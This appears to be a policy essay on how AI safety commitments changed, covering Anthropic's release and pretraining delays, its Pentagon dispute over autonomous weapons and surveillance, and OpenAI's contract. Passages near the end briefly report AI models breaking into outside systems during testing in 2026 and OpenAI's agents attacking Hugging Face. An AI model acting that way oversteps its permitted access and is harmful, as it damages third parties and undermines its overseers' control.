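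Many headlines merged the release pause with a separate decision about training. Anthropic had planned to begin pretraining its next model in November but put this off until January, a delay of at least six weeks, so that it could first improve alignment and the protection of its model weights. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* distinguishes the two decisions. The six-week delay applies to pretraining, and Anthropic gave no end date for the release pause.

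The release pause, like the one Anthropic promised in 2023, holds a model back until its safeguards are ready, but the two differ in most other respects.

| | Promised in 2023 | Announced in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Anthropic can build models faster than it can meet the safety procedures for their level | Anthropic finds its misuse classifiers below the standard it wants |
| What stops | Training, deployment or both | General release of new frontier models |
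| When it ends | When Anthropic meets the standard in its policy | When Anthropic is satisfied with the classifiers |
| Status | A standing commitment for future models | A decision about the present |

Anthropic had prepared for such a decision in April, when it noted in version 3.1 of the policy that it remained free to pause development whenever it thought this appropriate, even if the policy did not require it. Any company has that freedom. A promise to pause is useful because it also applies when the company would rather continue, and the 2026 decision does not show what Anthropic would do in that case.

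The decision weakens the strongest form of the argument against pausing unilaterally. Anthropic held back new models without waiting for competitors to do the same, and Amodei called the delays costly. Earlier in the year, by his account, the company had held back Mythos from February to June and probably given up much of a lead of several months. Careful companies can evidently tolerate some delay. But the delays were limited, and Amodei still considers stopping AI development altogether "both infeasible and undesirable". He said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He did not specify what evidence would convince the company, so this promise is much vaguer than the one it dropped.

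Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can verify the delays. Only the company knew the original date for pretraining, and only the company decides when its safeguards are good enough. It had already disclosed a training delay of more than a month in its October prospectus, as a risk to investors, and it kept shipping products, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9. The author accepts that something was probably postponed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The prospectus is therefore better evidence than the essay, but it supports only the training delay and cannot show whether the extra weeks made the next model safer.

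Some of the changes behind the delays are more substantial. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders from the teams that build its models. The company would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research on making future models more capable. Amodei proposed a longer waiting period, 60 to 90 days, for a possible law. The 14-day rule exempts safety research, and Anthropic decides what counts as safety research, which can be hard when the same experiment serves both safety and other purposes.

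Amodei wants lawmakers to take some of these decisions away from companies. He proposed mandatory risk assessments, independent tests and limits on recursive self-improvement, and suggested that the renamed US testing center could determine when a pause is warranted. Mowshowitz (thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*) supports independent audits of risk reports but asks who would conduct them and who would decide whether a report was good enough. He doubts that legislators can specify a report that a company could not game.

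Anthropic had also circulated a more limited bill in Congress that October. According to Tech Trenches, the draft would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, and only if there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. It would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure and outside evaluation. After the draft leaked, an Anthropic policy lead said the company would revise the language on state laws. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that states should be free to go further than a federal law in most areas.

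## Company limits on military use of AI

On February 24, 2026, the day Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, met Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to discuss two other limits. Anthropic would not let the US armed forces use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Google and OpenAI had already loosened their rules on military work. Anthropic refused to drop its limits, and the Pentagon barred it as a supplier.

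### How the three policies changed

Google restricted military uses of its AI after employees protested its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon program for which it analyzed drone footage. According to Fortune (2018), dozens of employees resigned in protest, and Google decided not to renew the contract. In June 2018, Google published AI principles that listed applications it would "not design or deploy". These included weapons "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people" and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms".

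Google alone decided what these phrases covered. Software that finds vehicles in drone footage can help a crew aim a missile, but Google could have argued that the software's principal purpose was to save analysts time. Fortune pointed out at the time that Google had not explained which weapons it meant or whose norms counted.

On February 4, 2025, Google replaced its AI principles with three broad tenets and dropped the list of excluded applications. Google's *Responsible AI* argued that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments should work together to build AI that "supports national security". Critics can no longer cite the ban on weapons if Google builds one, but the removal does not prove that it has done so since.

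OpenAI's usage policies prohibited "military and warfare" uses until January 2024. The company then deleted those words but kept a ban on using its services to develop or use weapons.

Anthropic added exceptions to its general policy. In June 2024 it began letting selected government agencies use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence, but it still ruled out weapons design and malicious cyber operations. By January 2026 its terms for the military also allowed offensive cyber operations.

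| Company | Earlier wording | Later wording | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | June 2018: no weapons mainly meant to injure people, no surveillance that violates accepted norms | February 2025: no list of excluded uses | Removed a ban |
| OpenAI | Until January 2024: no "military and warfare" uses | January 2024: no developing or using weapons | Removed a ban but kept a narrower one |
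| OpenAI | The January 2024 policy | February 2026: the Pentagon may use its models for "all lawful purposes", with some limits | Added an exception for one customer |
| Anthropic | General usage policy | June 2024 to January 2026: growing list of permitted intelligence and military uses | Added exceptions |
| Anthropic | No lethal autonomous warfare | June 2026: the same limit, which Amodei considers respected if "a human makes the final decision" | Kept the words and applied them to a reported strike |

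### The demand for "all lawful uses"

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives a history of the dispute that both sides largely accept. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon's security agency cleared Anthropic for classified work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military already contained the two limits, and nobody at the Pentagon had called them a security risk.

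In the fall of 2025 the department wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its AI platform. It told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause letting the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions, but not the two on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to put such a clause in every AI contract. Reason's *Anthropic CEO Refuses Pentagon Demands To Remove Safeguards on Military AI* (2026) quotes his instruction to use only models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

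In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) gave a different reason for each limit. (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department.) He defined fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and select and attack targets automatically. He thought that they might one day be critical to national defense, but that current models were not reliable enough to control them. Better models could therefore make this limit unnecessary. He wrote that Anthropic had offered to work with the department on reliability and that the department had not accepted.

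Amodei objected to mass surveillance on the grounds that the law had fallen behind the technology. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and a capable model could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, replied that surveillance that violates the Fourth Amendment is illegal and that the department would never do it. This did not address Amodei's concern, which was about legal surveillance. According to Tech Policy Press, the negotiations broke down over the bulk analysis of commercial data about Americans.

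An overseas military operation made the department more suspicious. According to *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), from the conservative site RedState, media accounts in the court record identified it as the January capture of Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Michael said that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in the operation while talking to a software vendor. The district court could not tell from the record whether the executive was worried about Claude's competence, the operation's legality or something else. Michael did not identify any attempt to stop Claude's use, and Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to it.

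Michael also said that Anthropic's leaders had told the department at a December meeting to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to a limit. Anthropic offered this to make the limits more flexible. But if Michael's account is accurate, the offer is also the best evidence for the department's complaint, because an officer under attack can't wait for a company to respond.

### The ultimatum and the penalties

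At the meeting on February 24, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. He gave the company until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label intended for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defense, to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused on February 26. He noted that the threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was dangerous and the other that it was essential.

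At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments that depended on it. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic.

The formal letter that Anthropic received on March 4 was much narrower. Amodei (2026) explained in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that it restricted customers only when they used Claude as a direct part of their Pentagon contracts. That same morning, Michael had emailed him about the latest draft of a new contract and written that "we are very close here". The talks failed, and on March 5 the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

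### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day of the deadline. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The company also said that it had asked the department to offer every AI company the same terms and that Anthropic should not be designated a supply chain risk.

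The red line on weapons is stricter than the contract. The contract says the department may not use OpenAI's system to direct autonomous weapons independently "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The clause therefore prohibits such use only where one of those already requires human control. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons calls for appropriate human judgment over the use of force and for senior officials to review new systems, but it does not ban them.

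OpenAI says its contract refers to the laws and policies "as they exist today", so the Pentagon could not weaken the limit by changing its own rules. In *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, Howard and Versweyveld (2026) conclude from the published wording and a long line of Supreme Court decisions that this claim appears to be incorrect. The wording gives OpenAI little support because the only date in the passage is in a sentence about testing, while the sentence about human control refers to policy in general.

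The original surveillance clause ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which implied that some monitoring was acceptable. On March 2, OpenAI and the department added a stronger promise not to use the system "intentionally" for domestic surveillance, including with data bought from commercial sources. They also agreed that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate contract. The new text covers the use of purchased data, which Amodei had warned about, so OpenAI got part of what Anthropic had wanted in writing. However, the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave it unclear what happens when analysts collect Americans' data while looking for foreigners.

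Besides the contract, OpenAI relies on running the models in the cloud, on its own classifiers to detect forbidden uses, and on employees with security clearances who work on the project. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model installed on the weapon. Cloud deployment is a real obstacle for a drone that has lost its radio link, but less of one for a connected weapon that receives targets from a remote computer.

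Anthropic knew much less about how the military used Claude. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic could not see the department's prompts and had no technical means of enforcing the two limits. Although Anthropic's wording was stricter, OpenAI was therefore better placed to notice a violation. In an internal memo that leaked in March, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater". He later apologized for the memo's tone.

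### Two courts, two statutes

The department had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company sued in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27. The law in that case concerned the risk that an "adversary" would sabotage or subvert a system. Lin found that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once the department had deployed it, and that officials had wanted to make a public example of a critic. She found the March 4 email hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. Other agencies were also discussing how to use Anthropic's Mythos model.

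The federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Pentagon on September 25 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The court applied a law that covers "any person" who might "manipulate" how a product works. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic does this when it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the majority did not doubt the company's "noble intentions" but held that its motives were irrelevant. On this interpretation, any developer that trains its models to refuse harmful requests could be a supply chain risk if the department finds the refusals dangerous enough.

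Judge Lin found that the limits on weapons and surveillance existed only in the contract. Judge Katsas pointed out that restrictions trained into Claude had stopped government users more than once. Both can be right, because Anthropic can train a model to refuse some requests without building in those two limits. In one of the incidents the government cited, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic helped fix the problem.

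The exclusion was still in force at the start of December. Contractors may not use Claude in Pentagon work, although the appeals court's ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. On October 13, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the administration opposed the request on November 18. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

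On November 20, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael said on television that the company was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reproduces his remarks, in which he also said that the department was not using Claude for "war activities" and complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. But RedState's account of the appeals court's ruling lists weapons development among the uses Anthropic had permitted, so nine months into the dispute, the public still could not tell exactly what the company had refused.

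### "A human makes the final decision"

The Pentagon kept using Claude during the phase-out, including in the war with Iran. On February 28, the first day of American operations, a missile hit an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed an estimated 120 children. In June, Manson and Chang reported in *Don't know if Claude AI used in strike at Iran school* that the Pentagon was investigating the strike and had not publicly claimed responsibility. They also reported that US Central Command was using Claude within the Maven Smart System, a platform that came out of Project Maven, to help generate "points of interest" for its operations. Their reporting does not confirm that Claude had any part in choosing the school.

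Amodei told Bloomberg that he did not know what role Claude or any other AI had played, but that the use had not violated Anthropic's policies. He said the company's principle was that "a human makes the final decision", and he thought the military had followed it in this case.

Under Amodei's February definition, a weapon is fully autonomous only if it takes people out of the loop entirely. If one officer approved the strike, it stayed within the limit, no matter how little the officer knew about the target. Amodei could therefore be right without knowing what Claude did, as long as no weapon selected and attacked the school by itself. But he had no independent way to confirm even that, because Anthropic can't see how the military uses its models. He could more accurately have said that he had no evidence of a violation.

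In February he justified the limit by writing that fully autonomous weapons could not be relied on to exercise the "critical judgment" of professional troops. That reason requires more than an officer's approval. An officer can exercise that judgment only with the power to refuse, enough time to examine the particular target, and some evidence besides the model's recommendation. If a model marks a warehouse as an ammunition depot because of an outdated satellite image, and the officer sees only the same image, the officer makes the final decision but has no way to catch the mistake.

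Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told Bloomberg that AI could speed up targeting until human approval was little more than a "rubber stamp". Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once directed Project Maven, warned that adding Claude to the system could dilute human judgment. He feared that officers would use the time saved to make more decisions rather than better ones.

Central Command said it hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 by April 6, an average of about 340 a day. At that pace, the approvals could have been either careful or nominal. If each target took an hour to review, about 42 people on duty around the clock could have handled the first day, and military planners normally prepare many opening targets before a war begins. But at one minute per target, a single officer could have approved all 1,000 in under 17 hours. Both procedures would satisfy the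 words "a human makes the final decision". To tell them apart, an investigator would need to know how long the reviews took, what the reviewers saw and how many proposed targets they rejected.

Amodei also said the strike illustrates why the principle matters. If the United States carried out the strike and an officer approved it, it also illustrates how little the principle can prevent. A human decision does make it clearer who is responsible, and an officer, unlike a model, can face a court-martial. This accountability is worth preserving, but it is a different benefit from protecting civilians against an unreliable system.

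Anthropic did not change the wording of its limit, and Amodei's interpretation fits the definition he published before the war. But by saying, on so little information, that the military had respected the limit, he made it easier to satisfy. The next time a reported strike raises the same question, officials can cite his statement that one person's approval is enough.

### Who should decide

The government has a strong claim to decide how its forces fight, because voters can remove a president but have no say over a company's usage policy. The America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in court, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that decisions about war belong to accountable officials. It adds that a supplier that can withhold or restrict a critical technology creates an operational risk, even if the supplier means no harm. The risk grows as the armed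 forces build their plans around a single model.

A supplier can also reasonably refuse to sell a product for a purpose it considers unsafe. Anthropic knows more than the Pentagon about how its models fail, and a targeting error can kill people who never agreed to the risk. Amodei accepted that the department could choose another contractor and offered to help with the transition. Judge Lin agreed that the department was free to switch. Such a refusal leaves the military's authority intact as long as other suppliers are available, and Hegseth had said there were many. The government's case would be harder to dismiss if every capable developer refused.

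The "all lawful uses" standard also gives the customer more freedom than the phrase suggests. Congress writes the statutes, but the department writes its own policy on autonomous weapons, and its lawyers are usually the first to decide what the law permits. An open letter published by the Foundation for American Innovation urged Congress to set the limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons itself. The Cato Institute also considers these questions a matter for Congress, and quotes Lin's statement in an earlier ruling that they were "not for this Court to answer in this litigation".

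The American Conservative's *The Big Problem with Anthropic’s ‘AI Safety’ Brand* argues that the dispute over two prohibited uses has also drawn attention away from the many permitted ones. Claude's reported work in Iran supports this criticism of the company, since a model that helps officers find and strike targets faster can affect many lives without crossing Anthropic's line on autonomy.

The Pentagon was never a party to the companies' public pledges, but it could change what they meant in practice. Hegseth's memo made a supplier's own limits grounds for rejecting that supplier, and the penalties against Anthropic showed other companies that they could lose more than one contract by refusing. This pressure cannot explain every change, since Google had dropped its ban eleven months before the memo. The department also controls most of the information about how its forces use the models,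 so Amodei could not check whether the limit he was defending was being followed. Its influence over OpenAI is more direct. The Pentagon can relax the limit on autonomous weapons by rewriting its own policy, unless OpenAI is right that its contract preserves the rules of early 2026.

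## Mechanisms that changed the meaning, compared across the cases

The table sets the decisive words of each commitment beside the meaning that later decisions gave them.

| Commitment | Original words | Meaning in practice | Kind of change | Who decided, and under what pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility to Protect (2005) | "prepared to take collective action, in a timely and decisive manner" | In Libya, an air campaign that continued until the government fell | Reinterpretation, according to defenders; redirection, according to critics | The intervening governments, in a fast-moving war |
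| Bletchley testing agreement (2023) | Tests "should be conducted before and after those models are deployed" | Tests by national institutes, mainly for security risks | Narrowing in both countries; redirection in the US | The British and US governments, after a change of president and amid rivalry with China |
| White House pledge (2023) | Red-teaming "for all major public releases of new models within scope" | In the 2026 accord, controls and audits within each company, with no public reports | Mostly narrowing, but tightening for models in training | Six companies and the White House, after AI models had broken into outside systems |
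| Seoul commitments (2024) | "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if its risks are intolerable | Each company sets its own thresholds, and OpenAI may relax safeguards if a rival lacks them | Reinterpretation and narrowing | Company leaders, under competition |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) | "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" | A promised delay only if Anthropic is clearly ahead or all its rivals are careful | Narrowing, by rewriting the text | Anthropic's leaders and board, under competition |
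| Limits on military use (from 2018) | Google would "not design or deploy" certain weapons; Anthropic ruled out fully autonomous ones | Google has no list of excluded uses; Anthropic considers its limit respected if "a human makes the final decision" | Repeal at Google; reinterpretation at Anthropic | Company leaders, at Anthropic under pressure from the Pentagon |

Nobody amended the texts agreed at the UN, at Bletchley and in Seoul. An amendment would have needed the consent of many governments or companies, so the meaning of the texts changed through later decisions, mandates and company policies. Anthropic and Google rewrote their own promises, which they could do without anyone else's consent.

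### Filling in undefined terms

Someone has to decide what an undefined term covers before anyone can act on it. The clearest example is the term "severe risks" in the Seoul commitments. The signatories never agreed on which risks were severe, so OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta could draw up different lists without violating the commitments.

Outsiders face the same problem when they try to hold a company to its commitments. Wang and colleagues had to write their own criteria before scoring the White House pledge because the text contained none.

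A definition can also make a commitment stricter, as it did when the drafters of the EU's code of practice fixed the list of risks themselves. Whether vague wording leads to a narrower commitment depends largely on who supplies the definition. In Seoul, the governments left that to the companies.

### Gaps between policy, practice and purpose

Sociologists use the word decoupling for a gap between an organization's formal policies and its daily work. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) draws on Meyer and Rowan's account of decoupling, in which an organization adopts a policy because outsiders expect one, then avoids the close inspection that would expose the gap. AI companies have a strong motive to do the same. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites Schuett's argument that pausing development costs so much that companies are tempted to comply only superficially.

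The 2023 White House pledge is the most likely example. At least ten of its sixteen signatories had published nothing that Wang and colleagues could count as evidence that they protected their model weights. But a company may protect its weights without publishing anything about it, and *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that outsiders often can't tell whether a company follows even its own framework. The theory also assumes that officials who promote a policy want organizations to take it seriously, which *Do policymakers mean what they say?* disputes. If some officials in 2023 mainly wanted a public show of agreement, a company that did little more than sign gave them what they wanted.

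In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell describe another kind of decoupling, in which an organization does exactly what its policy requires without getting closer to the policy's goal. They consider this gap between means and ends more common today, and more consequential, than the gap between policy and practice.

Anthropic's tests of biological knowledge fit this description closely, because the company ran them as promised and still could not tell whether its models were dangerous. Bromley and Powell expect such organizations to keep reforming themselves and to build increasingly complex internal structures. Zhu had counted nine versions of Anthropic's policy by September 2026, and the policy now comes with risk reports, a roadmap and a separate compliance framework. Bromley and Powell also expect these organizations to divert resources from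 their core goals. Anthropic shows less evidence of that, apart from its complaint that testing every three months forced teams to rush.

The two kinds of gap need different remedies. Under the 2026 White House accord, auditors are to check whether controls work "as intended". They could discover that nobody ran a test, but they would probably not notice that a test was uninformative.

Companies can also hide a change in the policy itself. Zhu compared revisions to twelve developers' public safety frameworks with the developers' own explanations of what had changed, tracing 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions. For 64 percent of material changes, a reader of the company's explanation would not have learned that the specific commitment had changed in that direction. For 30 percent, the explanation did not mention the change even in general terms. xAI published no explanation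 for any of its four revisions.

Companies failed to identify weakened commitments more often than strengthened ones, at rates of 70 and 52 percent by the stricter measure. Zhu considers two possible causes, structural secrecy and decoupling. Structural secrecy, a term from Diane Vaughan's work on the Challenger space shuttle disaster, means that specialization prevents anyone in an organization from seeing all of its deviations. This would leave gaps in the record, but it doesn't explain why more of the weakenings would be missing. Decoupling would produce that pattern, so it fits the figures better. However, a language model did the first round of coding, and no person other than Zhu coded the changes independently.

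Anthropic discloses changes to its policy better than its competitors do. Since version 2.2, it has published a marked-up copy of each revision, so anyone could see that it had narrowed its promise on insiders. When Zhu compared versions 3.0 and 3.1, the marked-up copy showed all five material changes. By the stricter measure, a reader without that copy would have missed two of them.

### Drift and conversion

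A commitment's effect can change while its text stays the same. *Beyond Continuity* (Streeck and Thelen, 2005) collects studies of such gradual change in the institutions of rich democracies. *Drift and conversion* (Hacker, Pierson and Thelen, 2015) defines the two forms that matter most here. In drift, the rules stay in place while their surroundings change. The US minimum wage, for example, loses value as prices rise unless Congress raises it. In conversion, people use an existing rule or institution for a new purpose. American companies did this with the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890, a law against business trusts, when they persuaded federal courts that union organizing was also "in restraint of trade".

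The 2023 White House pledge drifted. Its red-teaming promise applied only to major public releases, so it covered less of the danger once models began breaking into outside systems during testing. Galvin and Hacker (2020), in *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*, note that in the most interesting cases, people who benefit from drift deliberately block an update. Nothing suggests that anyone did so here. The White House and the companies appear simply to have left the text alone until the 2026 accord.

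Legislators guard against drift by building in automatic updates, such as linking a benefit to inflation. Anthropic similarly required new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute. An automatic update can also loosen a rule, as Meta's "uniquely enable" test does whenever a rival releases an equally dangerous model.

Galvin and Hacker studied drift in American labor law, health care, welfare and disability insurance. They found that drift mobilizes the people it harms and encourages new groups to form, but that these groups must work around the old rule because it is still in force. The embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI resemble such a workaround in that they gained access through separate agreements rather than a revision of the 2023 pledge. The resemblance is loose because METR was evaluating models long before the accord.

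The US testing institute is the clearest case of conversion. The Biden administration set it up to advance the science of AI safety, and the Trump administration also gave it the task of defending American companies against foreign regulation. The institute kept testing models, so this was partly what Galvin and Hacker call layering, putting a new policy on top of an old one. If NATO's critics are right about Libya, the Security Council's mandate is another case of conversion.

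The Pentagon's case against Anthropic resembles the Sherman Act example. Officials took a law about suppliers who might "manipulate" a product and used it against a company that trains its model to refuse certain requests. An appeals court accepted this reading in September 2026, much as earlier courts had accepted that a union could restrain trade. The comparison assumes that Congress was thinking of saboteurs, but the appeals court said "manipulate" covers more than sabotage.

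### When companies define compliance

Laws often leave as much undefined as voluntary pledges do. In *The endogeneity of legal regulation* (1999), Lauren Edelman and two colleagues argue that organizations and professional advisers respond to such laws by devising procedures that look like those of the legal system, and that courts then begin to accept these procedures as signs of fairness. Their example is the internal grievance procedure, which American employers adopted in response to equal opportunity law. The procedure began as a gesture of compliance but acquired legal value, and the law came to require roughly what employers were already doing.

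AI companies started even earlier. Anthropic published its policy two years before California passed SB 53. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) says it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation of a company's own framework. Companies can therefore argue for a narrow reading of their own words, as OpenAI did over GPT-5.3-Codex.

According to Zhu, Anthropic's separate compliance framework repeats California's law almost word for word in its promise to explain material updates within thirty days. The framework also includes an itemized list of changes for four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but readers cannot check the list because Anthropic has withdrawn the three earlier texts from the site that hosted them. Zhu argues that California and the EU require the wrong document, because a company must justify a revision but does not have to identify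 every commitment it changed.

In Edelman's last step, courts defer to common practice. For AI frameworks, this is still a prediction. If judges treat the typical framework as proof of reasonable care, common industry practice could become the legal standard without any legislator choosing it. The EU has some protection against this because its AI Office can challenge a company's own test of acceptable risk.

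### Opponents of a norm, and norms without content

Research on norms has focused mostly on "norm entrepreneurs", the people and governments that promote new norms. Bloomfield (2015), in *Norm antipreneurs and theorising resistance to normative change*, calls those who resist new norms "antipreneurs". When the existing order is well established, antipreneurs have tactical and strategic advantages that earlier research underestimated. For example, they can often preserve that order by waiting.

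The Pentagon was in this position in its dispute with Anthropic. It defended the long-established view that governments decide how their forces use a weapon, while Anthropic wanted a say in those decisions. The Pentagon already had the contracts, the classified information and the legal powers, and it could buy from someone else. Anthropic could refuse to sell but could not impose its limits on other suppliers.

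Bloomfield adds two intermediate roles, the "competitor entrepreneur" and the "creative resister". Brazil after Libya seems closest to the creative resister, because it accepted the Responsibility to Protect but tried to attach conditions to the use of force. Here too the status quo had the advantage, because governments that wanted no such conditions on the next intervention only had to leave the Security Council's procedures as they were.

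A norm can also lose its content while everyone still affirms it. The conference paper *Exploring modalities of norms hollowing out* (2026) examines the duty to rescue people at sea and the norm against using the military at home. It argues that antipreneurs, the actors who resist a norm, hollow out such norms with harmless-sounding language that makes exceptions seem normal. Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons is the AI commitment most exposed to this, because even a cursory approval would count as a human's final decision. But the wording about a final decision came from the company that had given up government business to defend the limit, and the public can't tell whether the approvals were cursory.

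The British security institute did nearly the reverse by dropping the word "safety" but keeping most of its safety research. A change in vocabulary is therefore poor evidence for or against hollowing out.

### Which pressures narrowed the commitments and which tightened them

Competition between companies did the most to narrow the promises to pause. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that when one laboratory weakens its standards, others have a market incentive to follow. It adds that no outside body could object or demand a justification when Anthropic revised its policy in May 2025. OpenAI followed Anthropic in adding an exception for when rivals are careless, which fits this argument. But OpenAI also followed Anthropic in a stricter practice, admitting embedded evaluators. Letting in a few outsiders is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping work on a model, which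 may be why competition for a good reputation worked in that case.

The change of government in Washington narrowed the range of risks that officials addressed, but led them to treat cybersecurity more strictly. The Trump administration dropped discrimination and fairness from the US institute's agenda. It also forced Anthropic to withdraw two models over a cybersecurity risk, which went further than anything the Biden administration had done with a released model.

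Rivalry between states mostly narrowed or redirected the commitments. It gave the US institute a reason to compare Chinese models with American ones, and the White House distrusted sharing enough to ask companies to withhold new models even from testers in Britain, an ally. Pressure from a powerful customer had a similar effect. The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses" left room only for limits already in the law or in Pentagon policy.

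Public incidents were the main reason commitments became stricter. After the break-ins of summer 2026, six companies extended their promised controls to training, and OpenAI stopped more work in September than its framework clearly required. Two other incidents had no such effect. The war in Libya led Brazil to propose stricter conditions, which the Security Council did not adopt. After the missile strike on the school in Minab, Anthropic kept its existing limit and said that the military had respected it.

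The difference may come from who had to answer for the harm. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, the Senate was investigating, and OpenAI could change its training rules the same day. In Libya, the governments that had waged the campaign could also block new conditions. At Minab, the Pentagon had not publicly claimed responsibility, and Anthropic could not see what its model had done. An incident seems to tighten a commitment when the people who control the rule also face consequences for what went wrong, though four incidents are weak evidence for this.

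### Learning or erosion?

The main rival explanation is that people revise their promises because they have learned something. Companies wrote their first safety policies before anyone had tried to apply one, so some rules were bound to be impractical. Learning can also tighten a rule, as when OpenAI discovered in September 2026 that its case for the safety of a training run relied on a false assumption about internet access. But in the introduction to their 2005 book, Streeck and Thelen warn against treating every observed change as a minor adjustment that keeps the existing system going.

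If companies changed their commitments only because of what they learned, they should have found some rules too strict and others too lax. Zhu found that 75 percent of the traced changes weakened or removed a commitment. This counts against a pure learning explanation but doesn't refute it, because a company that promised too much at first would mostly loosen its policy even if it revised in good faith. Zhu also classified changes that went both ways as weakenings, and the 75 percent figure appears to exclude entirely new commitments, such as Anthropic's risk reports.

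Carrozza (2026), in *Neither convergence nor resistance*, offers a third reading, in which people who adopt a norm combine it with their own values and institutions. In Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines, AI ethics rules mix foreign and local ideas, while cybersecurity rules follow Western standards with little adaptation. Departing from the original text is therefore not always a failure. This argument is a better defense of a government that adapts a foreign norm than of a company that relaxes its own rule.

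Motives are hard to observe, but several signs can help to separate learning from erosion:

- **Timing.** A change made long before a rule begins to bind gives the company little immediate relief. A change made just as the rule starts to bite is more suspicious, although people also learn most when they first apply a rule.
- **Evidence.** Someone who has learned something can say what it was. It is also worth asking whether the same evidence would have supported a stricter rule.
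- **Exchange.** A reviser who still wants to reach the original goal will usually replace a rule that failed.
- **Gain.** Erosion is more likely if the benefit goes mainly to the party that the rule was meant to restrain.

| Sign | Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause (February 2026) | From the White House pledge of 2023 to the accord of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Before a pause was due, but as its models approached the higher levels | Three years into the pledge, and soon after companies disclosed the break-ins |
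| Evidence | Tests could not establish whether a model was dangerous | The break-ins support controls during training; the accord gives no reason for leaving out public reports |
| Exchange | Risk reports, dated goals and some outside review | Controls during training, an outside auditor and a board committee |
| Gain | Anthropic can keep up with its rivals; the public learns more about its reasoning | The companies made no new promise to publish; their directors gain a formal role |

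Anthropic learned that its tests gave no clear warning. A company that cannot tell whether a model is dangerous could decide to stop earlier, but Anthropic drew the opposite conclusion because it expected less careful rivals to continue without it. Learning explains the new risk reports reasonably well, but competition better explains the loss of the promise to pause. The reports do not replace that promise, because a company can describe a danger fully and still go ahead.

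The mechanisms are easier to separate in the White House texts. The new controls on training are a direct response to what happened in the summer of 2026, so learning best explains them. Learning does not explain why the signatories left out the security of model weights. The drafters had to leave things out of a one-page accord, but they had a better example to work from. Wang and colleagues note that a 2024 White House pledge against image-based sexual abuse already followed some of their recommendations for writing commitments.

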